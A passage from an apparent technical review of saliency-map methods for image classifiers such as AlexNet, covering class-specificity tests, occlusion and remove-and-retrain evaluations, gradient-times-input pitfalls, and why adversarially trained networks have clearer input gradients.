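Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so scoring a map against boxes is a poor test of whether it distinguishes between classes. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, tested this on torchvision's AlexNet with mosaics of four photographs, two of the chosen class and two of other classes. As in the grid test, the score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the photographs of the chosen class, so a random map would score about 0.5.

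| Method | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Dogs and cats, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 0.51 |

This is the clearest evidence that AlexNet's deeper maps are more specific to a class. The dog-and-cat version of AlexNet was 96% accurate, so confusion between the animals doesn't explain the near-chance scores of the two pixel methods. As with the grid test, those scores don't rule out a bright spot on the right animal. The test didn't include the plain gradient, but SmoothGrad is an average of such gradients, so the two probably have similar problems.

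Layer-wise relevance propagation works all the way down to the pixels, so a class-specific map doesn't have to come from a deep layer. It divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, using rules instead of derivatives. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* found that it can do well at every layer, but that the results depend heavily on the choice of rules.

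Computing a map at a deeper layer isn't enough to locate a class better. Zhang and colleagues computed excitation backprop maps from the fifth convolutional layer of CNN-S. The basic version, which passes signals back only through positive weights, scored 73.7% in the pointing game on VOC07 and 35.0% on COCO, below the pixel gradient's 78.6% and 38.7%. When they subtracted a map for "not this class", the scores rose to 78.7% and 43.0%. On COCO, the improvement over the gradient therefore depended on this subtraction, not just on the choice of layer.

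### The price in resolution

Neighbouring positions in AlexNet's 13 by 13 grid are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, but the filter sizes and strides mean that a patch of 163 by 163 pixels can influence each position. That patch covers 53% of a 224 by 224 image. Enlarging the map puts the brightness at the centre of the patch, but the whiskers that caused it could be some distance away. A smooth blob over the cat's face is therefore weaker evidence about individual pixels than it appears to be.

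The grid's resolution also seems to affect how accurate the boxes are. The original GoogLeNet has a 7 by 7 grid, and its class activation maps gave the right box for 59% of correctly classified photographs. After Zhou and colleagues removed some layers to get a 14 by 14 grid and retrained the network, the share rose to 67%. The retraining may account for some of the difference.

Moving Grad-CAM to an earlier layer gives a finer grid but locates the class less accurately. For AlexNet and the class "tiger cat", Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse at shallower layers. Early feature maps detect edges and colours that occur all over a photograph. Grad-CAM gives each feature map only one weight, so an edge detector that is active on both a cat and a sofa makes both bright in the Grad-CAM map.

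The Grad-CAM paper also describes multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to recover detail. In a study with AlexNet and VGG-16, 43 people saw maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and had to name the object each map was for. They were right 61% of the time with the combined map and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. The information about the class comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map, but the sharp whiskers and stripes still come from guided backpropagation, so they remain poor evidence of what AlexNet used.

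### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the few layers above it, whereas the pixel gradient has to account for every layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* argues that a fair comparison has to use the same layer for both methods. It makes such comparisons on seven networks newer than AlexNet, using the four-photograph grid test.

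Much of Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared at the last convolutional layer, where integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the activations located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did. The first two methods became steadily worse at layers closer to the input, while Grad-CAM was poor everywhere except near the last layer.

Heavy blurring also brought the pixel maps close to the deep ones. On VGG19, integrated gradients computed at the pixels and then blurred did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.78, up from 0.3 without the blur.

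The blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a grid 448 pixels wide, while neighbouring positions in VGG19's last layer are 16 pixels apart. The blurred pixel map was therefore no sharper than the deep map it matched.

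## Do the highlighted pixels decide the classification?

A saliency map can highlight the cat and still mark the wrong pixels for explaining why AlexNet classified the photograph as "cat". The map shows which pixels the cat score is most sensitive to, and back-propagation computes that sensitivity exactly. Sensitivity is different from the cat's location, which a person can outline, and from the content that the score depends on. Finding that content requires changing the photograph and running the network again.

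### Object, sensitivity and evidence

In Fleuret's occlusion test on VGG19, the square of average colour moved across each photograph two pixels at a time, which takes about 9,400 runs of the network for an image 224 pixels wide. The elephant's ears mattered most to the elephant output, and the dog's head mattered most to the "labrador" output. For a photograph of a penguin, however, the ice mattered a lot and the penguin did not. A box around the penguin would correctly locate it but would not show what the network relied on. The SmoothGrad map for VGG19 in the same lecture highlights the penguin's head, so a map based on gradients gives little sign that the network depends on the ice.

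A map can also highlight an object that often appears with the one being classified. Zhang and colleagues show GoogLeNet maps for "sink" that highlight the tap, and the same confusion between skis and ski poles. They attribute this to training photographs in which the two objects appear together, and count these maps as failures. The maps do fail to locate the named object, but they may correctly show the evidence the network uses if GoogLeNet recognises sinks by their taps. Covering the tap and running the network again would show whether it does. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the map for the tag "father" mostly highlights the child.

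Ordinary training does nothing to stop a network from relying on cues that merely accompany a class. Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish these cues, such as the highway behind a car, from cues that belong to the class, such as the car's body. A network that relies on highways can do well on test photographs from the same source as the training photographs, then fail on a car in a field.

The absence of something can also be evidence for a class. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly by the strokes it lacks on the left. A map that highlighted exactly the digit's pixels would omit this evidence. They also say that derivatives show what change would make an image more or less like a car to the classifier, not what in the image is evidence for a car.

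### Why a slope need not predict a removal

Like saturation, duplicate features can make the gradient miss a feature that the classification depends on. Suppose the cat score is the larger of two ear detections, 5 for the left ear and 4.9 for the right, as it could be after max pooling. The whole gradient goes to the left ear. Covering the left ear lowers the score by only 0.1, because the score then comes from the right ear, and covering only the right ear changes nothing. Covering both lowers the score by 5. The gradient therefore misses the right ear, and covering one ear at a time makes both look unimportant, although the score depends entirely on them.

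The direction of the change matters as much as its size. In the earlier example, where every input had a derivative of 0.0001 per brightness level, changing each input by one level in the right direction shifted AlexNet's score by about 15. That could change the classification from "cat" to another class, though no viewer would notice the difference in the image. Covering a 32-pixel square changes only 3,072 inputs, but by perhaps 50 levels each. If the directions of those changes are unrelated to the signs of the derivatives, most of the effects cancel and the gradient predicts a change of only about 0.3. The real change may be far larger, because steps of 50 levels switch many ReLUs on or off.

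Faint changes computed from the gradient can flip a network's answer, yet gradient maps may be poor at picking out important regions. Samek and colleagues explain how both can be true. The faint changes follow one specific direction across the whole image, whereas the researchers' tests count a region as important if changing it in almost any way destroys the prediction.

### Covering parts of the photograph

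Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion in 2013 to test whether their AlexNet-type network identified the object or just used its surroundings. They slid a grey square over three photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at each position. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not a ball in the picture, the most probable label was "tennis ball".

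The other two photographs show that a strong response inside the network isn't evidence of what the classification depends on either. In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the most active map responded to faces, but the classifier depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects, but three photographs are weak evidence for a general claim, and the penguin example shows that at least one later network can depend on the background.

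A grey square also adds something to the picture. It has sharp edges and may itself resemble an object, so the output can fall because of what the square adds as well as what it hides. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced the square with plausible fillings. Their method, prediction difference analysis, takes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, fills it in ten different ways that fit the pixels around it, and averages the resulting class probabilities. It then compares the odds of the class, p / (1 − p), with and without the original patch:

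weight of evidence = log₂(odds with the patch) − log₂(odds without it)

If the probability of "cat" is 0.9 with the patch and averages 0.6 without it, the odds are 9 and 1.5, and the weight of evidence is log₂(9/1.5), or about 2.6. A negative value means that the patch counts against the class. Each pixel's score is the average weight of evidence over all the patches that contain it. Analyzing one photograph requires more than 460,000 runs of the network, which took about 20 minutes for AlexNet and 70 for VGG-16.

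Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that replacing a single pixel measurably changed AlexNet's output. For a photograph of elephants, AlexNet's three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three class scores looked alike, but the maps for the probabilities differed, and AlexNet used the ears to tell the kinds apart. AlexNet seemed to rely more on context than GoogLeNet or VGG-16 did, because it treated the sky behind a balloon as evidence. VGG-16 relied mostly on the balloon's basket, perhaps because the basket distinguishes a balloon from a parachute, the network's second guess.

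The finding about the sky is suggestive but weak, since the comparison covers only two photographs. It may also be partly due to the replacement pixels, which Zintgraf's group drew from a multivariate normal distribution whose spread doesn't depend on the surrounding pixels. The replacements therefore add as much variation to a plain sky as to a leafy tree, and AlexNet may have reacted to the added grain. The group expected better models of natural images to give better results. They also showed their maps beside gradient maps for 34 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, but gave no measure of which were more accurate.

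### Removing regions in the order of the map

Samek and colleagues turned occlusion into a test of maps. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours, starting with the one the map ranked highest. If the map is right about the evidence, the score of the predicted class should fall quickly. They summarised the fall as the average drop over the first L steps:

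AOPC = average over images of [1/(L + 1)] Σ_{k=0}^{L} (f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ))

Here f(x⁰) is the output for the intact image and f(xᵏ) is the output after k replacements. If the output goes from 10 to 8 to 5, the drops are 0, 2 and 5, and the AOPC is their average, 2.33. They replaced 100 squares per image, about 16% of its area, and repeated the process ten times with new random colours.

The test is directly relevant to AlexNet because Samek's group ran it on networks of that type. For ImageNet photographs, they used CaffeNet, the Caffe reference model. For two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397, they used a classifier of the same design trained on MIT Places. Each collection supplied 5,040 images.

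Layer-wise relevance propagation, which members of the group had helped to develop, had the largest AOPC on all three collections, followed by the deconvolutional network. The gradient did worst. It was clearly better than a random order on MIT Places, at least at first, but worse than random on SUN397. The classifier had never trained on SUN397, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are less meaningful on images unlike its training data. The maps did best on ImageNet, where the photographs are less cluttered and the evidence is more concentrated.

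These results make it hard to treat a gradient map as a ranking of evidence, even for an AlexNet-type network. The main objection is that a photograph with 100 squares of random colour is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the replaced regions mattered. The comparison partly answers this by using the same kind of squares for every map and for the random order. But squares scattered according to one map damage the image differently from squares clustered according to another.

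*Interpretable explanations of black boxes by meaningful perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) found another risk in choosing regions by their effect on the output: a search for changes with a large effect usually ends in odd patterns that exploit the network's adversarial weaknesses. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) limits the search to smooth masks of a fixed area and looks for the one that changes the output most.

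### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network can lose just because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

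Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, builds on this result:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy.

The better the map, the lower the accuracy of the new networks. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 kinds of map on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal on all three collections. They also did no better than an edge detector, and ordinary SmoothGrad didn't improve them.

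Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the two methods give nearly the same map when the average gradient is small, as Hooker's group found for many images. Both therefore mainly mark the pixels whose derivatives vary most across the noisy copies.

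The result for the plain gradient counts less against a 2013-style saliency map than it seems to, because the formula Hooker and colleagues give for the gradient has no absolute value, so their ranking apparently put large negative derivatives last. Squaring the derivatives, which ranks them by magnitude, made the gradient slightly better than random, but that is still a poor result for a map that is supposed to show what a network relies on.

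The problem with retraining, as Yang and colleagues object, is that the new networks are not the one that produced the map. A test with artificial data by Hooker's group shows why this matters. Each example had 16 features, all of which contained a shared disturbance, but only four contained information about the label. When the group removed the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began to remove the informative four. The group took this as a success for retraining. But a linear model fitted to such data uses the 12 features to subtract the disturbance, like the dark second pixel in the lighting example. The original model did depend on them, and retraining hid this dependence. ROAR therefore measures where the data contain information about the label, which can differ from what a particular network uses.

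Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. They accept that if accuracy stays high, the removed pixels may still have been informative, because other pixels can carry the same information.

The pattern of removed pixels can also affect the result. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Unlike a random ranking, a gradient ranking may trace part of the object's outline, which could be one reason it did worse. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias related to a map's blurriness, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test without retraining. A network can guess one missing pixel from its neighbours but not the middle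 of a large hole, so a map that removes solid areas has an advantage. This may explain some of the lead of the successful variants in Hooker's study, which removed whole objects.

### Bright pixels where there is no signal

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the two ends of the ranking. Their measure, DiffROAR, keeps only the k% of values with the largest derivatives in every image, sets the rest to zero, and trains a new network. It then does the same with the k% that have the smallest derivatives:

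DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative result means the values with small derivatives were more useful for the task than those with large ones. Shah and colleagues ranked the values by the magnitude of the derivative, so the problem with signs doesn't arise.

The results depended on the data and the network. For a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, DiffROAR was positive for every k below 100%. On small pictures of clothing, ranking pixels by gradient worked no better than ranking them at random. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative for every k below 40%, which means the brightest pixels of the map were less useful for identifying the class than the darkest.

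DiffROAR also tests new networks instead of the original. Shah's group found broadly similar results without retraining, though these were less consistent across networks. To remove the remaining doubt, they built BlockMNIST, a set of images in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with lines through it, which is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

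Networks trained on BlockMNIST were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their answers, so the square is not evidence for the class. Yet the gradient maps of a ResNet18 and of a fully connected network marked the square as well as the digit. When Shah's group trained networks on images in which the digit was always at the top, the maps marked only the digit. The group calls the marking of the square feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images.

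A simplified case shows how a saliency map can highlight empty parts of an image. Suppose an image has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and all the others are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every image correctly, and its derivative with respect to each of them is 1, so the map highlights all five positions even though four are empty. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can reach a solution whose gradient is equally large at every position where a signal could appear, and zero where none ever does. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

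The derivatives at the empty positions are correct, since putting a signal there would change the score, but they describe how the network would respond to a different image. This may partly explain the highlighted pixels on the blank wall behind a cat in AlexNet's map. Cats appear in all parts of photographs, so a network that can detect them anywhere may be sensitive to small cat-like changes in the wall pixels. However, BlockMNIST is much simpler than ImageNet, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with AlexNet.

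The watermark test by Yang and colleagues avoids both deletion and retraining. They replace the pixels that a map ranks highest with clean ones, then check that the watermark's class loses support and the true class regains it. A change that only exploited an adversarial weakness would reduce support for the watermark's class without restoring support for the true class. A watermark is unusually compact evidence, so a method that finds it may still struggle with a cat that the network could recognise by its ears, coat or whiskers.

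### Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value is meant to measure how much the pixel contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to that pixel. This works fully in the ten-number example, where the four empty positions get zero and the position with the signal gets all the credit.

It works there because zero means "nothing here". In a photograph, the meaning of zero depends on how the software encodes colour. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, show that this can change the map without changing the classifier. If someone adds a fixed amount m to every input, adjusting the constants in the first layer restores all the original outputs:

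b₂ = b₁ − w · m

Shifting the pixel scale changes the product of each pixel's value and its weight, but not the weights, the score or the gradient. For example, if the score is S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1 and an image has the values 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the pixels contribute 0.6 and −0.4, and the score is 1.2. On a scale from −1 to 0, the same image has the values −0.8 and −0.2, and the constant becomes 3.5. The score is still 1.2, but the contributions are now −2.4 and 0.1, so the first pixel counts against the class instead of for it.

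Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this with two equivalent networks for handwritten digits. The gradient maps were identical, but the maps of gradient times pixel value differed. Integrated gradients also differed with an all-zero baseline, but not with a black baseline, because black moved along with the scale. When the researchers added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the constants to cancel it, the checkerboard appeared even in the maps with a black baseline.

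Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data as a partial remedy, since this fixes the encoding. Another response is to state what zero stands for. For AlexNet, zero is the average colour, which is a grey. The sum of the products over a square is then a gradient-based estimate of how far the score would fall if that grey covered the square. Parts of a cat that are already this grey correctly contribute nothing to the estimate, but leaving them out would be wrong if the comparison were with black.

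The prediction is easy to check against the real effect. This code continues from the earlier examples and covers 49 squares in turn:

```python
score = model(x)[0, 281]                     # tabby
g, = torch.autograd.grad(score, x)
product = (g * x).detach()

for top in range(0, 224, 32):
    for left in range(0, 224, 32):
        square = (..., slice(top, top + 32), slice(left, left + 32))
        y = x.detach().clone()
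        y[square] = 0                        # average colour
        actual = score.item() - model(y)[0, 281].item()
        print(top, left, product[square].sum().item(), actual)
```

If the two columns disagree strongly, the gradient is a poor guide to the evidence in that photograph. Even if both columns indicate that a square doesn't matter, the network may still be using a similar feature elsewhere in the photograph.

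### Finding cues that nobody expected

People draw saliency maps partly to catch networks relying on something they shouldn't, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images so that networks demonstrably came to rely on them, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested, which included pixel maps, were ineffective, especially for artefacts without a visible shape, such as a blurred background. Pixel maps also sometimes made a network appear to rely on an artefact when it didn't.

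A map is more useful to someone who already suspects a particular cue. If the map for "boat" is bright on the water, that is a reason to test whether the network relies on the water to recognize boats. The map alone doesn't establish this, because experiments on BlockMNIST show that a bright region can be irrelevant to the answer.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for a baseline. It is linear if the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding each feature to different sets of the others. For model classes as flexible as neural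 networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, including predicting how the output responds to a change in a feature and identifying spurious features.

A model with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose the cat score depends only on the strength of the whiskers, which is 4 in the photograph. In one network, the score rises steadily from 0 to 5 as the strength goes from 0 to 4. In another, it rises from 0 to 8 at a strength of 2, then falls steadily to 5 at a strength of 4. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires a contribution of 5 in both cases, although slightly stronger whiskers would raise the score in the first network and lower it in the second. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorems don't apply to it, and its values of 1.25 and −1.5 distinguish the two networks. But those values don't show that removing the whiskers would lower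 both scores by 5.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first, and note that running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then work better than a complicated method. For a suspected background cue, Mucsányi and colleagues suggest testing the same object on a new background, the background with the object removed or replaced, and objects from one class on backgrounds from another. If AlexNet still classifies a photograph as "boat" after the boat has been edited out, the water is enough to produce that classification, however bright the boat was in the saliency map.

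## Why does adversarial training make input gradients clearer?

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small hostile changes to its input. At each training step, software looks for the change to each photograph that raises the loss most, within a fixed size limit, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed photographs. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

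average over training images of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ)

where L is the training loss, y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change δ. The input gradients of a network trained this way usually follow the outlines of the object, even though the software computes the map exactly as before.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described the effect for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad animal classes. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. The group only clipped extreme gradient values and rescaled the brightness. They judged the maps by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

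Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put a number on the effect. Their measure, alignment, is large when the map resembles the photograph:

alignment = |x · ∇S| / ‖∇S‖

For a two-class linear classifier with the score w · x, alignment equals the distance from the image to the nearest image that gets the other label. If the image is (3, 4) and the weights are (1, 0), the alignment and the distance are both 3. With weights of (3, 4), both are 5, the highest value possible for this image. The linear classifier hardest to fool on a given image therefore has a gradient proportional to that image.

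Etmann and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by training ResNet-50 networks with increasingly strong penalties on the size of the gradient, which also makes networks more robust. The median alignment rose with the median robustness. Within a single network, though, the photographs it classified most robustly didn't have visibly better aligned maps, which they attribute to how far such networks are from linear. Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity, because in a photograph of a cat on a sofa, a map that reproduces the sofa scores as well as one that reproduces the cat.

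### A robust version of AlexNet

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared torchvision's AlexNet with an adversarially trained AlexNet. The adversarial changes to the training images had an L2 norm of at most 3, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image, a change of the maximum size shifts each colour value by about two of the usual 256 brightness levels.

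| Network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52% | 0.18% |
| Robust AlexNet | 39.83% | 22.27% |

The robust network's filters are much smoother than those of the ordinary AlexNet. Their average total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights, is 64, compared with 110 for AlexNet. When Chen and colleagues added noise to photographs, the first feature maps became rougher in AlexNet but hardly changed in roughness in the robust network. The backward pass uses the same filters, so smoother filters should also give smoother gradients.

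Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, measured whether the maps locate objects better. For each design, they used 2,000 ImageNet photographs that both the ordinary and the robust version classify correctly, and left out objects whose box covers more than half the image. These are the results for the plain gradient:

| Network | Pointing game, ordinary | Pointing game, robust | Correct boxes, ordinary | Correct boxes, robust |
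|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.5% | 79.9% | 43.0% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.4% | 85.8% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.5% | 86.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |

AlexNet gains only about 3 points on each test, while ResNet-50 gains about 22 and 18. On a random set of 2,000 photographs, including misclassified ones, AlexNet's pointing score rose from 70.6% to 71.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Boxes based on integrated gradients were correct less often for the robust AlexNet (36.7%) than for the ordinary one (43.9%). Most of the dramatic pictures in this literature come from ResNets, and they exaggerate how much adversarial training improves localization in AlexNet.

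Tests that delete pixels in the order of the map can't establish whether the robust AlexNet's maps are better than the ordinary one's, because the robust network is much less confident. On these photographs, it gives the correct class an average probability of 0.41, against 0.79 for the ordinary network. Across the networks in the study, average confidence correlated at 0.88 with the average deletion score. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using such tests to compare networks that differ in confidence.

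### A penalty on slope

Suppose an attack may change every colour value by up to ε. If ε is small, the worst such change raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so adversarial training approximately minimises

L + ε Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|

For a linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind exactly. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why the maps of robust neural networks are sparse, with a few bright pixels on a dark background. A penalty on absolute values tends to push small values to zero. The paper's measurements confirm that adversarial training makes the maps sparser.

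This account fits the robust AlexNet less well. Its training limited the Euclidean length of the change to the image, which in effect penalises the Euclidean length of the gradient. This penalty shrinks large derivatives the most and does not particularly tend to make derivatives zero.

Some of the slope that adversarial training removes was useful. Tsipras and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data that has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time. But an attack that shifts each one by 0.06 against the label makes it wrong almost every time. Adversarial training against this attack gives a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of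 the time, with or without the attack.

The accurate classifier's map would have 10,000 equally faint pixels, and the robust classifier's map would have a single bright pixel. The robust classifier's map is much clearer, but the faint pixels are real evidence for the class, and ignoring them lowers accuracy. If ImageNet is similar, part of the speckle in AlexNet's map may come from weak cues that help it classify, and losing them may be part of why the robust version is 17 points less accurate.

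### Changes that leave the set of natural images

The penalty must shrink some derivatives more than others, because shrinking them all by the same factor would leave the map unchanged after rescaling. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that it mainly removes sensitivity to changes that no natural image would show, such as random grain. Most small changes to a photograph are of this kind, though some, such as slightly brighter fur, give another plausible photograph.

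Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so suppose that two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every natural image. The scores 3x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then both equal 2x₁ on natural images, so the ordinary training loss is the same for both. Adversarial training favours the second because its gradient, (1, 1), is shorter than (3, −1). The difference between the gradients is (2, −2), a speckle pattern that affects the score only in unnatural images, where x₁ and x₂ are not equal.

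Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, a gradient points along natural changes to exactly the extent that the network's output is insensitive to unnatural ones. This geometric result doesn't show that robust training makes networks insensitive to unnatural changes. They argue that it does, because removing slope along natural changes makes the classes harder to tell apart, while removing slope along unnatural changes does not. They support this argument with experiments but don't prove it.

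They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to increasing levels of robustness and used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to estimate which changes to an image are natural. As robustness increased, the networks first became less sensitive to unnatural changes, while their sensitivity to natural ones stayed about the same. With still more robustness, both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The group measured a map's clarity by how closely it matched the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to make an image more typical of its class. By this measure, moderately robust networks had the clearest maps.

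The pattern held for several kinds of robust training, so it doesn't require adversarial examples. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, had already found clear gradients with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the image.

Even an ideal classifier's gradient can highlight areas outside the object. Srinivas and colleagues show that it leaves out only the parts of an image that carry no information about the class. They add that when the classes are many and varied, there may be no such parts, because the background is also informative. ImageNet, where boats appear on water, may be an example.

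*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of images that the network confidently assigns to a class. The match was no better than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones, which suggests that robust networks are only a little closer to capturing how natural images vary. The comparison is between whole sets of images, so it doesn't contradict the clear gradients at individual photographs.

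### A model of images inside the classifier

Srinivas and Fleuret had earlier proposed a different explanation. Their shift argument shows that score gradients can change completely while the classifications stay the same, so they looked for another reason why the gradients have any structure at all. They treat the exponential of a class score as a measure of how probable an image is among images of that class:

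p(x | c) ∝ exp(S_c(x))

On this reading, the score gradient points towards more typical images of the class. They hypothesize that gradients look structured when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

They tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a score-matching term to the training loss of a ResNet-18. The term favors networks in which noise lowers the correct class's score and the score has little slope at the photograph. After this training, the score tends to peak near real photographs. For comparison, they trained one network with a penalty on only the gradient's size, and another with "anti-score-matching", which makes the implicit model worse.

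They also used each network's score gradients to turn random pixels into images. The last column gives the share of these images that a separately trained network assigned to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

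Score matching and the gradient penalty gave visibly clearer maps than ordinary training, and anti-score-matching gave the noisiest. The clearer maps were also better for finding pixels the network didn't need. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the network with the noisiest maps was more accurate than the score-matched one.

The experiment doesn't isolate the model of images as the cause, however. The plain gradient penalty worked about as well without any term for the distribution of images. Anti-score-matching also makes the score curve more sharply, which could roughen the gradient by itself. The ordinary network's implicit model gave noisy images a higher probability than real ones, so it was a poor model of photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training works similarly to score matching. The simpler account, that training removes slope the classifier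 doesn't need, explains most of the same results.

### A clear map of a different network

Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps of all four networks to rank pixels for the ordinary network. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradient at identifying pixels it could do without. But the network that supplies the map and the network being tested both rely on the object, so any good outline of the object might do as well. The result therefore doesn't justify using a robust AlexNet's map in place of AlexNet's, since that map can't show anything peculiar to AlexNet.

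The two versions of AlexNet differ in what they detect. Chen and colleagues showed them images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin. When the standard version named one of the two objects, it chose the one matching the shape 26% of the time, compared with 65% for the robust version. The robust version also has 13 fewer feature maps that detect cats, 30 fewer that detect dogs and 40 more that detect sky. If the standard version recognises a tabby mainly by its fur, a crisp outline of the cat from the robust version is misleading about how the standard version recognises it.

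The two versions also often predict different classes. AlexNet correctly classifies about 28,260 of the 50,000 validation photographs. The robust version correctly classifies 17,693 of those and misclassifies the rest, about 37%.

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) trains for clear gradients by adding a loss term that makes input gradients follow natural changes, to test whether such networks reveal more about their training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out that, conversely, training for clear gradients can make a network more robust. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find natural-looking edits that would change a classification.

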